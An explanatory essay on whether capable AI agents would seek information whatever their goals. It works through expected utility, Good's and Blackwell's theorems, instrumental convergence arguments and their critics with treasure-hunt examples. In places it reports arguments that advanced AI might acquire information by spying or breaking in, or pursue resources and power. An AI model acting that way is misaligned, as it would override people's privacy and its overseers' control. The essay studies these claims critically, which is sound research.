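# Information-seeking as an instrumental goal of advanced AI, and how information is measured

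## Goals, uncertainty and the question of information

Information-seeking is acting in order to learn something. A robot that turns its camera towards a noise is seeking information, as is an oil company that pays for a seismic survey before it drills. In the theory of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), information-seeking is one of a short list of behaviours that several writers expect from highly capable systems, almost regardless of their purpose. If these writers are right, people could predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its goals. The prediction also makes it important to define what counts as getting more information. A page of random digits, a one-word message that overturns a firm belief and a living animal each contain a lot of information by one standard and rather little by another.

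### Agents and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects their results to serve its goals. The system can be of any kind. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) included neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, so long as they take the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. An agent also does not need feelings. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which plays better than the best humans and is neither happy nor sad about it.

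To express how well a result serves a goal, decision theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility. On the usual modern reading the number records preference and nothing else, so an agent that would rather give its money away than spend it on dinners simply assigns the higher utility to giving. An agent rarely knows for sure which outcome an action will bring. It therefore ranks actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action:

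EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

How much an agent prefers one outcome to another can change what it should do, even if its order of preference stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather (dry but encumbered), while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. Taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the order of preference stays the same but the values become 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The strength of an agent's preferences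 can also determine whether it should pay for a forecast.

Omohundro's argument that a real AI system would behave like this starts from an agent with circular preferences, which prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It keeps driving between the cities, using up time and fuel without improving its position by its own standards. Rivals can exploit such flaws, so a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove them first, and the end point of that process is an agent that maximises expected utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less convinced by the related argument about beliefs, in which a clever bookmaker can take all the money of an agent whose probabilities are incoherent. An agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by being somewhat incoherent and may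 save some mental effort.

Bostrom's point seems right, and it makes the expected-utility agent an idealisation that real systems may approach but not reach. Most of the arguments about information-seeking still rely on this model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

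### Final, instrumental and convergent goals

A final goal (some writers say "terminal") is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the same book's website, gives three deliberately unrealistic examples of final goals: calculating as many digits of pi as possible, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. These goals have nothing in common as ends, but the work of pursuing them overlaps a good deal, since factories can make computers for the first, diamonds for the second, and walls and robots to guard the button for the third. A well-functioning agent keeps an instrumental goal only as long as it is useful, so the pi-calculator has no reason to build another factory once factories stop helping it calculate pi.

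Factories are a candidate for a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that agents with very different final goals would share. The idea goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of goals have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to file one. His own version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will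 probably pursue them.

Bostrom paired this with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If every clever agent ended up with the same final goals, there would be little point in asking what agents do whatever their goals are. One objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If there are, a clever enough agent might discover them and be moved by them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at fitting means to ends and still lack whatever faculty moral insight requires. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) discusses moral realism as one of four possible weak points in the theory.

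Information had only a small place in these early accounts. The abstract of Omohundro's earlier paper does not list it separately. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he stated explicitly that systems would be motivated to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors", and he treated this as part of acquiring resources. Bostrom included it under improving thinking, in a single sentence saying that agents will "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". Neither explained how to measure information.

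Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a semi-formal test for whether a behaviour X is convergent. The test divides all possible strategies into those that include X and those that do not, and considers a vast collection of goals, each simple enough to write as a short computer program. X is convergent if, for at least 90% of those goals, the best strategy the agent can find includes X. The entry describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary, and the count is a thought experiment, so whether X passes is a matter of judgement. X must be part of the best strategy, not just one that beats doing nothing. For example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but it is a poor strategy when someone else sells a ticket for $400.

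Behaviours described in general terms are also more likely to pass the test. "Acquire resources" passes far more easily than "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", because a narrow method is likely to have some better alternative. The same should largely hold for information. "Find something out before acting" is about as broad as a strategy can be. "Find out as much as possible" and "study this particular planet" are much narrower, so predicting either requires a further argument.

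A convergent goal also doesn't need a separate desire behind it. Arbital again uses air travel as an example. Passengers all have tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a diamond-maker might commission geological surveys for centuries without any curiosity, if curiosity means wanting information as a final goal.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

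An agent that is unsure about the world needs a rule for revising its probabilities. Suppose that a treasure worth 100 units of utility lies at one of two sites, A or B, with equal probability. The agent can dig only once, and it gets nothing if it picks the wrong site. It may want the treasure to pay for computers or for diamonds, but the calculation is the same. A detector reads either "A" or "B" and is right 80% of the time, whichever site holds the treasure.

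The agent's prior is its set of probabilities before an observation, here 0.5 for each site. Its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the core ideas of this approach to a paper by Thomas Bayes of 1763.) For the reading "A" the rule is:

P(treasure at A, given reading "A") = P(reading "A", given treasure at A) × P(treasure at A) / P(reading "A")

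The numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The denominator includes both correct and mistaken readings of "A", so it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The posterior is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for site A and 0.2 for site B. A reading of "B" reverses these probabilities.

Some people find it easier to count. In 50 of 100 such treasure hunts the treasure is at A, and in the other 50 it is at B. The detector reads "A" in 40 of the hunts where the treasure is at A and, wrongly, in 10 of those where it is at B. So when the detector reads "A", the treasure is there in 40 of 50 hunts.

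The posterior equals the detector's accuracy here only because the prior was even. If the agent had started out 90% sure of site A and then got a reading of "B", its probability for B would have risen from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and it would still think A more than twice as likely as B.

Prior and posterior are also relative to a piece of evidence, so the posterior from one reading serves as the prior for the next. Suppose the agent with the even prior takes a second reading, whose error is independent of the first reading's error. If both readings are "A", its probability for A rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to about 0.94. If the first is "A" and the second is "B", the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then returns to 0.5.

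### Exploring and exploiting

With the detector, getting information and benefiting from it are separate steps. Often, though, an agent can learn an action's reward only by taking that action. An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it takes another action to learn about it. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent faces a row of levers with unknown rewards and has too little time to pull them all. artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that the name comes from slang for a slot machine.

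Suppose an agent can choose between two levers. One is known to pay 5 on every pull. The other pays either 0 every time or 8 every time, with equal probability, and a single pull reveals which. With one pull left, the agent should take the sure 5, because the unknown lever is worth only 4 on average. With two pulls left, it should try the unknown lever first. That pull is still worth 4 on average, but the agent can then choose the better lever, so the second pull has an equal chance of paying 8 or 5. The expected total is 10.5, compared with 10 from pulling the known lever twice. With ten pulls left, the expected totals are 62.5 and 50. The advantage of trying the unknown lever grows because the agent has more pulls in which to use what it learns.

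In real problems, rewards may arrive long after the action that earned them, so an agent's early estimates can mislead it about which actions are good. Many of these problems still follow the same basic pattern, in which the agent explores for a while, learns roughly how much the options vary, and then settles on one. While exploring, it forgoes the reward it would have received from the best action it knows.

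### What is in dispute

One dispute is whether capable agents would seek information whatever their final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect that they would tend to, but Bostrom adds that there is no general reason to expect an agent to pursue knowledge it has no use for. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much information an agent would want, about what, and for how long.

The other dispute is about how to measure information. Information can mean surprise, so that an observation carries more information if it was less probable beforehand. It can mean a change in knowledge, measured by how far an observation moves the agent's probabilities. Or it can mean how much it takes to produce something from what already exists, measured by the length of the program or the computing time required.

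These measures differ even in the simple treasure example. After reading "A" and then "B", the agent has seen two things it could not have predicted with confidence, but its probabilities are exactly what they were at the start. Whether it has gained any information depends on which measure is used and on whether the readings are scored separately or as a pair.

None of the three is a measure of truth or meaning. Everyday speech is inconsistent about whether information must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information* points out that most people would accept that someone who gets the information that it is raining knows that it is raining, yet would also say that secret services sometimes spread false information. The philosopher Luciano Floridi resolves the conflict by defining information, in its semantic sense, as data that are well-formed, meaningful and true. The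 quantitative measures have no such requirement. The detector names the wrong site one time in five, and the agent, which cannot tell, raises its probability for that site from 0.5 to 0.8, just as it would after a correct reading. The false reading therefore contains exactly as much information as the true one, whether information is measured as surprise or as a change in the agent's probabilities.

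## The case that capable agents would seek information

An agent deciding where to dig needs to know whether a reading is worth having, and a measure of how surprising the reading was is little help with that. The value of information is the increase in expected utility from being able to observe something before choosing. The engineer Ronald Howard gave the idea its standard form in 1966. He argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker, because that also depends on the consequences of deciding wrongly.

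In the treasure example, an agent without the detector digs at either site and has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. An agent with the detector digs where the reading points, finds the treasure in 80 hunts out of 100, and has an expected utility of 80. The reading is therefore worth 80 − 50 = 30, and the agent should be willing to give up any amount of utility below 30 units to get it. A perfect detector would be worth 50, which is the most any information about the site can be worth, since an agent cannot do better than find the treasure every time.

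The same detector can also be worth nothing. An agent that starts out 90% sure of site A still thinks A is more likely after a reading of "B". The reading changes its beliefs a lot, but the agent digs at A whatever the reading is, so its expected utility is 90 with or without the detector.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent's best choice. Write e for a possible result of the observation, and EU(a, given e) for the expected utility of action a once the agent has updated on e. An agent's present probability for any event is the average of the probabilities it might hold after looking, each weighted by the chance of the result that would lead to it. In the example, the agent's 0.5 for site A equals 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2. Expected utilities average in the same way:

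EU(a) = sum over all results e of P(e) × EU(a, given e)

Now let a* be the action that looks best on present evidence. An agent that does not look takes a*, so its expected utility is:

Without looking = sum over all results e of P(e) × EU(a*, given e)

An agent that looks can choose a different action after each result, and it chooses whichever is then best:

After looking = sum over all results e of P(e) × (the largest EU(a, given e) of any action a)

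Whatever the result, the agent can still choose a*, so its best available action has at least as much expected utility as a*. Looking therefore never lowers the total, and raises it exactly when some possible result would make another action better than a*.

If the two sites are equally likely, a* can be "dig at A". Its value is 80 after a reading of "A" and 20 after a reading of "B", for an average of 50. The best action is worth 80 after either reading, so the expected value is 80 if the agent looks first. The gain of 30 comes entirely from the hunts in which the reading is "B" and the agent changes its plan.

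The proof assumes that looking uses no time or other resources, that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then choose its best action, and that looking changes neither the available actions nor their results. Bostrom mentions some ways these conditions can fail. The guarantee also covers only the results the agent expects given its own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the detector were right only 30% of the time and the agent trusted it, the agent would find the treasure in 30 hunts out of 100, instead of the 50 it would find without the detector.

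### When one source is better than another

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell had proved a more general result about when one source of information is at least as good as another. Under Blackwell's theorem, source X is at least as good as source Y for every agent, whatever its prior, options and utilities, exactly when Y is a garbled version of X. This means that someone who had only X's readings could imitate Y by altering them at random, without any further access to the truth.

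A detector that is right 70% of the time at either site is a garbled version of the 80% detector. Reversing the better detector's readings at random, one time in six, gives a result that is right with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. The owner of the better detector could do this and then act as the owner of the worse one would, so it can never do worse. That is one half of the theorem. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if Y is not a garbled version of X, there is some decision problem in which the owner of Y does better than the owner of X. A broken detector that always reads "A" is a garbled version of every source, which also shows that free evidence cannot hurt.

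Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. For example, a scanner might always read "A" when the treasure is at A, and read "A" or "B" with equal probability when it is at B. A reading of "B" then proves that the treasure is at B, while a reading of "A" leaves a probability of two thirds for A. In the original problem the agent's expected utility with the scanner is 75, so the scanner is worth 25, less than the detector's 30. Now suppose the agent loses 500 units if it digs at the wrong site, and gets 0 if it declines to dig. Following the detector would yield 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20, so the agent declines and the detector is worth nothing. The scanner is still worth 25, because it gives a certain "B" in a quarter of the hunts and the agent digs only in those.

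Every agent has reason to accept a better version of the detector if it is free, but the choice between the detector and the scanner depends on what the agent stands to lose. Knowing only that an agent is seeking information is therefore not enough to predict which of the two it would choose.

### Planning over future beliefs

An agent that acts over a longer period can plan in terms of its own future beliefs, treating its current probabilities as the state it is in. A reading moves it from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and digging ends the hunt with an expected payoff that depends on its probabilities at that point. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites the classical results behind this method, by Sondik (1971) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). They showed that an agent that cannot observe the state of the world directly can still act optimally using only its current probabilities,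 without keeping the rest of its history.

An agent that plans several steps ahead can find value in readings that would be useless individually. After one reading of "A", the agent is 80% sure of site A. If a second reading is "B", that probability falls only to 50%, where A is still as good as B, so a second reading on its own is worth nothing. But the next two readings might both be "B", which would lower the probability of A to 20% and make B the better site. The agent can plan to take a second reading, and to take a third only if the second contradicts the first. This plan raises its expected utility from 80 to 89.6 and uses 1.32 readings on average. If each reading reduces utility by 1 unit, the plan is still worth following, but an agent that considered only the next reading would stop and dig.

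The agent takes these readings only because the best plans include them. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that calculating the value of information can thus lead an agent to seek it, as curiosity leads people to.

### Why the argument covers so many goals

The agent's goal entered these calculations only as the number 100. Suppose another agent also has to dig once but wants the treasure to stay buried. The detector is just as useful to this agent, because digging where the detector does not point lowers the chance of uncovering the treasure from 50% to 20%.

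Almost any goal leaves an agent with uncertain choices. A system that calculates digits of pi has to decide which chips to build and where to get power, and one that makes diamonds has to find carbon. Neither is likely to know the answers at the start, and either might learn something that would change what it does next, so by Good's theorem both would gain in expectation from free evidence. The core of the case for convergence is that the same reasoning applies to any final goal for which some choice matters and new evidence could change that choice.

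Bostrom argues that agents with many different goals have reason to improve their reasoning, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. He extends this argument to information, which helps agents for similar reasons. He thinks the incentive to improve reasoning would be especially strong for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it preferred.

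He also describes how a very small goal could lead to endless checking. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, test whether there are 32 and whether each meets the specification. It could then test again in case it had made a mistake. Each test adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. It would then seek information without limit, but only about its paperclips.

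Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the general argument. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy for moving through the tree yields a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives the agent at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. To model ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

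He proves that, given two situations, such an agent is more likely to choose the one that offers a strictly larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses that situation with probability 1. It would also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Information fits into this framework because an agent can always ignore what it learns, so any lottery available before a free observation is still available afterwards. In the treasure hunt, the chance of finding the treasure without the detector is 0.5 whatever the agent does. With the detector, the agent can follow the readings, go against them, or mix the two policies, and so can set the chance anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Because 0.5 lies strictly inside this range, an agent that prefers either outcome to the other would want the detector.

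Tarsney counts both new evidence and better use of existing evidence as acquiring information, and he concludes that his results cover the claim that information is a convergent instrumental goal. He notes that their predictive power is limited because acquiring information almost always uses some resources, and most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so neither option offers all the lotteries of the other. I. J. Good's result has the same limit. Both are still useful approximations when gathering information takes few resources and the stakes are high.

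*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) offers weaker support. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's resources determine which actions it can take in each. Resources include anything that makes further actions possible, such as technology. They are never detrimental, because they "can only lead to more freedom of action". Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, but the resources it could extract there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. If the agent recovers whatever resources it spends on extraction, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

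This model supports convergence on information only by analogy, in that knowledge, like resources, makes new strategies possible. The agent in the model seizes resources without seeking any information because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, it is more or less omniscient. It knows what every action will do, so no observation could change its choice, and information has no value to it. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further convergent goals, including acquiring information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

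### What a capable agent must have learned

Another line of work examines what an agent must already know to do what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot retrain by making random decisions and watching the results, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

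In the theorems, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and a shift is an outside change to one or more of them. The agent knows which shift has occurred, receives some observations and makes a single decision. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. If the agent is optimal under every such shift and every random mixture of shifts, an observer who sees only its decisions can reconstruct the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

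To reconstruct the model, the observer gradually changes the mixture of two shifts until the agent's decision flips. At that point, an optimal agent's two decisions have equal expected utility, which gives the observer an equation about the environment. Enough of these equations determine the model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe and reach all of them. The probabilities of moving between states are fixed. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n, where δ is its failure rate.

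To extract the agent's knowledge, the researchers give it a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that an action sometimes leads to a certain state. The agent can commit itself to achieving that result at most k times in 100 attempts, or to achieving it more than k times. An optimal agent that prefers "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 upwards is behaving as if the probability were about 0.3. Any agent that chooses well between such goals must, in effect, have this probability encoded in its policy, its rule for choosing actions. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

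square root of [2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3 and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the bound is about 0.09 at depth 101 and 0.009 at depth 10,001. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals. But a very capable agent may know little about rare events. For P = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times P, even for an agent that always does as well as the best possible one.

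Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind. Similarly, the value of exploring the unknown lever depended on having later pulls in which to use the result.

Two later papers relax the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, which applies only to agents that never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that their failure rate is below one half, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, not on every goal, and considers agents that cannot observe the full state of the world. An observer may then be unable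 to recover the underlying probabilities, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observable behaviour. But an agent that does well on enough prediction tasks must still keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. Work by Sondik and by Kaelbling and colleagues had shown that beliefs are enough for optimal action, and Nayebi shows that something like them is also necessary, at least for the distinctions that the tasks test.

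### Having a model and seeking one

All these theorems concern what a capable agent has learned, not how it learned it. Training may have supplied all of that knowledge. In the experiments by Richens and colleagues, for example, the agents chose none of the actions that produced their training data. The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, recorded what happened as a random policy acted in it, and trained the agents on the recordings. Longer recordings produced agents that could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from those agents were more accurate.

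The 2024 theorems allow even less investigation. They cover only decisions that do not affect the environment, so an agent cannot run an experiment and then use the result. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to more active tasks. They also point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that training will produce one. If the training data fit several models, the agent cannot tell which is right and will fail under some of the shifts.

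That last point makes the theorems somewhat relevant to information-seeking. If an agent's training has left gaps that matter for its goals, it can become more capable only if someone fills them. Richens and colleagues expect that agents will need to do some learning during use in domains that are too hard to model in advance. An agent that planned over its future beliefs would want to collect the missing data itself, for the reasons given by Good's theorem. But its developers could instead collect the data and retrain it, and the resulting agent would satisfy the theorems just as well.

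Richens and Everitt discuss a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. It learned from sequences of moves that the researchers supplied and had no way to obtain more.

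## The case that the tendency is limited

Some much more capable agents might, like the Othello network, get what they need to know from others. Bostrom points out that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Knowledge also takes time and effort to acquire and memory to store, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

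An agent that can get good advice still needs some information, because it has to ask for the advice and find out whether the adviser is reliable. But it may do very little investigating of its own.

### Useful to have, but not always worth getting

In his convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that many agents will probably pursue something because it would help with many goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his goals, but he is not likely to try to become one, because the wealth matters less to him than the time it would take, and he might fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery. It might check which shop is open, but it would not gather information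 that doesn't help it deliver the milk sooner.

Agents can also have several goals at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He is arguing against the prediction that AI systems would seek power over humanity, but the point applies to information too. Omohundro listed spying and breaking in as ways to acquire information, but an agent that puts some value on privacy might want the information and still not break in. Thorstad also distinguishes between whether agents pursue something and how far they pursue it, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

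Gallow tests the convergence thesis with a model. He assumes that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, and treats its desires as a random draw. He assigns each way the world might go a number for how much the agent desires it. The average of the possible numbers is the same for every world, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and the numbers for different worlds are independent. He then asks, for a particular decision, how likely each available act is to have the highest expected utility.

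In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to choose either. With three or more, there is a small bias towards more predictable acts, at least if the agent's desires follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an act with a nearly certain result is close to the agent's desire for a single world, which may be very high or very low. An act with many possible results averages over many desires, so the highs and lows partly cancel. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. Over a series of decisions, the agent also tends to favour options that leave it more choices later and, in many cases, to keep its present desires.

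Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement and, if anything, expects a bias against it, because an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. He does not treat information-gathering separately, but his model can be applied to the treasure hunt. An agent that reads the detector first can dig in a different place after each reading, so it has more choices later. Suppose it has a separate desire about every combination of whether it looked, what the detector read, where it dug and where the treasure was, each drawn from the same normal distribution. Then the chance that it prefers to use the free detector is only about 54%.

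In Tarsney's model, the same agent would be certain to want the detector, because it cares only about the final outcome. Gallow's agent might dislike having looked as strongly as another agent likes finding treasure. Gallow defends this assumption by arguing that different acts in the real world always have different consequences, and that an agent calculating pi might simply prefer not to take time away from its calculations. This is a good reason to doubt that looking ever has no downside. But it would be odd if training an agent to find treasure gave it equally strong desires about every detail of the search. The less an agent cares about such details, the closer it comes to Tarsney's result.

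### What looking uses up

Good's theorem applies only when the evidence is free and the agent interprets it correctly and maximises expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three further conditions. The agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, the agent must be dynamically consistent (it will carry out the plans it now thinks best), and its prior must be a proper probability distribution, even over infinitely many possibilities.

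The tendency most often fails because gathering information uses resources. In the original treasure hunt, the detector is worth 30 units, so an agent that would lose 31 units by delaying to use it should dig at once. Deciding whether to gather information also takes computation, and an agent that tried to calculate the value of every possible observation would never start digging.

One reply is that a superintelligence would need much less time, energy and computing to get information. Gallow considers the same reply about resources and technology, and objects that it assumes something about the agent's goals, because a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want. The objection is right about delay, which matters only if the agent dislikes it. It is less convincing about energy or computing time, because an agent that gets the same information with less energy has more left over for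 almost any goal. Still, getting information almost always uses some resources, as Tarsney accepts, and this limits how much an agent investigates. It will seek only information that is worth more than the resources needed to get it.

### When other people react to the news

Information can also be harmful because of what other people do with it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an economy in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad (probability 0.4). A person's utility is the natural logarithm of this year's corn plus the natural logarithm of next year's. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in one kind of weather. Everyone starts with an expected utility of 9.537.

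Suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. He sells his claims to bad-weather corn, which only he knows are worthless, and buys good-weather claims, so next year he has 333 units instead of 200. Averaged over both possible forecasts, learning the weather secretly raises his expected utility from 9.537 to 10.210. But if everyone hears the forecast at the same time, prices change immediately and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. Expected utility stays at 9.537, so the public forecast is worth nothing.

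Public news can do harm if it arrives before people have insured one another, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two farmers have the same logarithmic utility, and dry and wet years are equally likely. One will harvest 200 units of corn in a dry year and 80 in a wet one, and the other the reverse. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 140 units whatever happens, with a utility of ln 140, or 4.94. If a free, reliable public forecast comes first, the farmer who is about to do well has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of 200 or 80 units, and an expected utility of (ln 200 + ln 80) / 2, or 4.84. A certain harvest of about 126.5 units would give the same utility, so the forecast leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of about 13.5 units.

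The farmers can avoid the loss by signing the contract before they listen to the forecast. An agent might instead keep its information secret, though this doesn't always work. If one farmer suspects that the other has seen a forecast, an offer to pool the harvests starts to look like a trap. Bostrom makes the related point that the usual proof that information never has negative value assumes that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind.

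Whether public news does net harm depends on what else people can do with it. Hirshleifer found that a public forecast has value once people can change what they produce. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models public information that helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens their ability to insure one another. In that model, the information is undesirable on balance only under certain conditions. The harm seems likely to matter mainly in insurance and finance, where people trade unresolved risks. Even there, an agent may have more reason to seek information in secret than to avoid it, because secret foreknowledge was so profitable in Hirshleifer's example.

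### Caution and unknown probabilities

Some agents may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In one version of her theory, the agent values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much.

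Suppose an agent that follows this rule can dig only at site A, or can sell its right to dig for 60 units. The treasure is still equally likely to be at A or B. Digging without the detector scores 0.5² × 100 = 25, so the agent sells and gets 60. If it uses the detector and the reading is "A", digging scores 0.8² × 100 = 64, so it digs. If the reading is "B", it sells. Before looking, the agent can see that this plan would bring 100 units with probability 0.4, 60 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.1. The plan's score is:

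0.9² × 60 + 0.4² × 40 = 55

This is less than 60, so the agent does better by its own standard by refusing the free reading. An agent that maximises expected utility would want the reading, because the same plan has an expected utility of 70.

Other agents may not assign a single probability to each event. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes an experiment in which people value bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn has a known even mix of two colours, and the other has an unknown mix. People value bets on either colour equally within each urn, but they value bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability can explain this, because valuing both colours equally implies a probability of one half in each urn. A more general theory replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions. One common rule is then to choose the act with the highest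 minimum expected utility across the set.

This rule can also make an agent prefer to avoid free evidence. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and drawn a ball from the unknown urn, both out of sight. The agent has a ticket that pays 100 if the coin landed heads, and it can sell the ticket for 40. It keeps the ticket, which has an expected utility of 50. If it then hears that the results match (heads and red, or tails and black), heads becomes exactly as probable as red, which might be anything from 0 to 1. The ticket's lowest expected utility falls to 0, so the agent sells. It would also sell if it heard that the results did not match. The agent can foresee that either message would make it sell, so it would prefer not to hear.

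Both kinds of agent could solve the problem by choosing a plan in advance and sticking to it. The cautious agent could look at the detector and sell regardless of the reading, and the ticket-holder could keep its ticket. The harm also requires rather special circumstances. If the cautious agent could dig at either site and had no offer to sell, the detector would raise its score from 25 to 64. It is unclear whether advanced AI systems would have these attitudes to risk. Omohundro expects systems that can rewrite themselves to become expected-utility maximisers, but Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that optimisation leads to this.

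### Misread evidence

An agent can follow the evidence and do worse because it interprets the evidence badly. For example, suppose an agent is rightly 90% sure that the treasure is at site A, but forgets this as soon as its detector gives a reading. The detector is right 80% of the time, so the agent becomes 80% sure of whichever site it points to and digs there. It finds the treasure in 80 hunts out of 100, when it would have found it in 90 without the detector.

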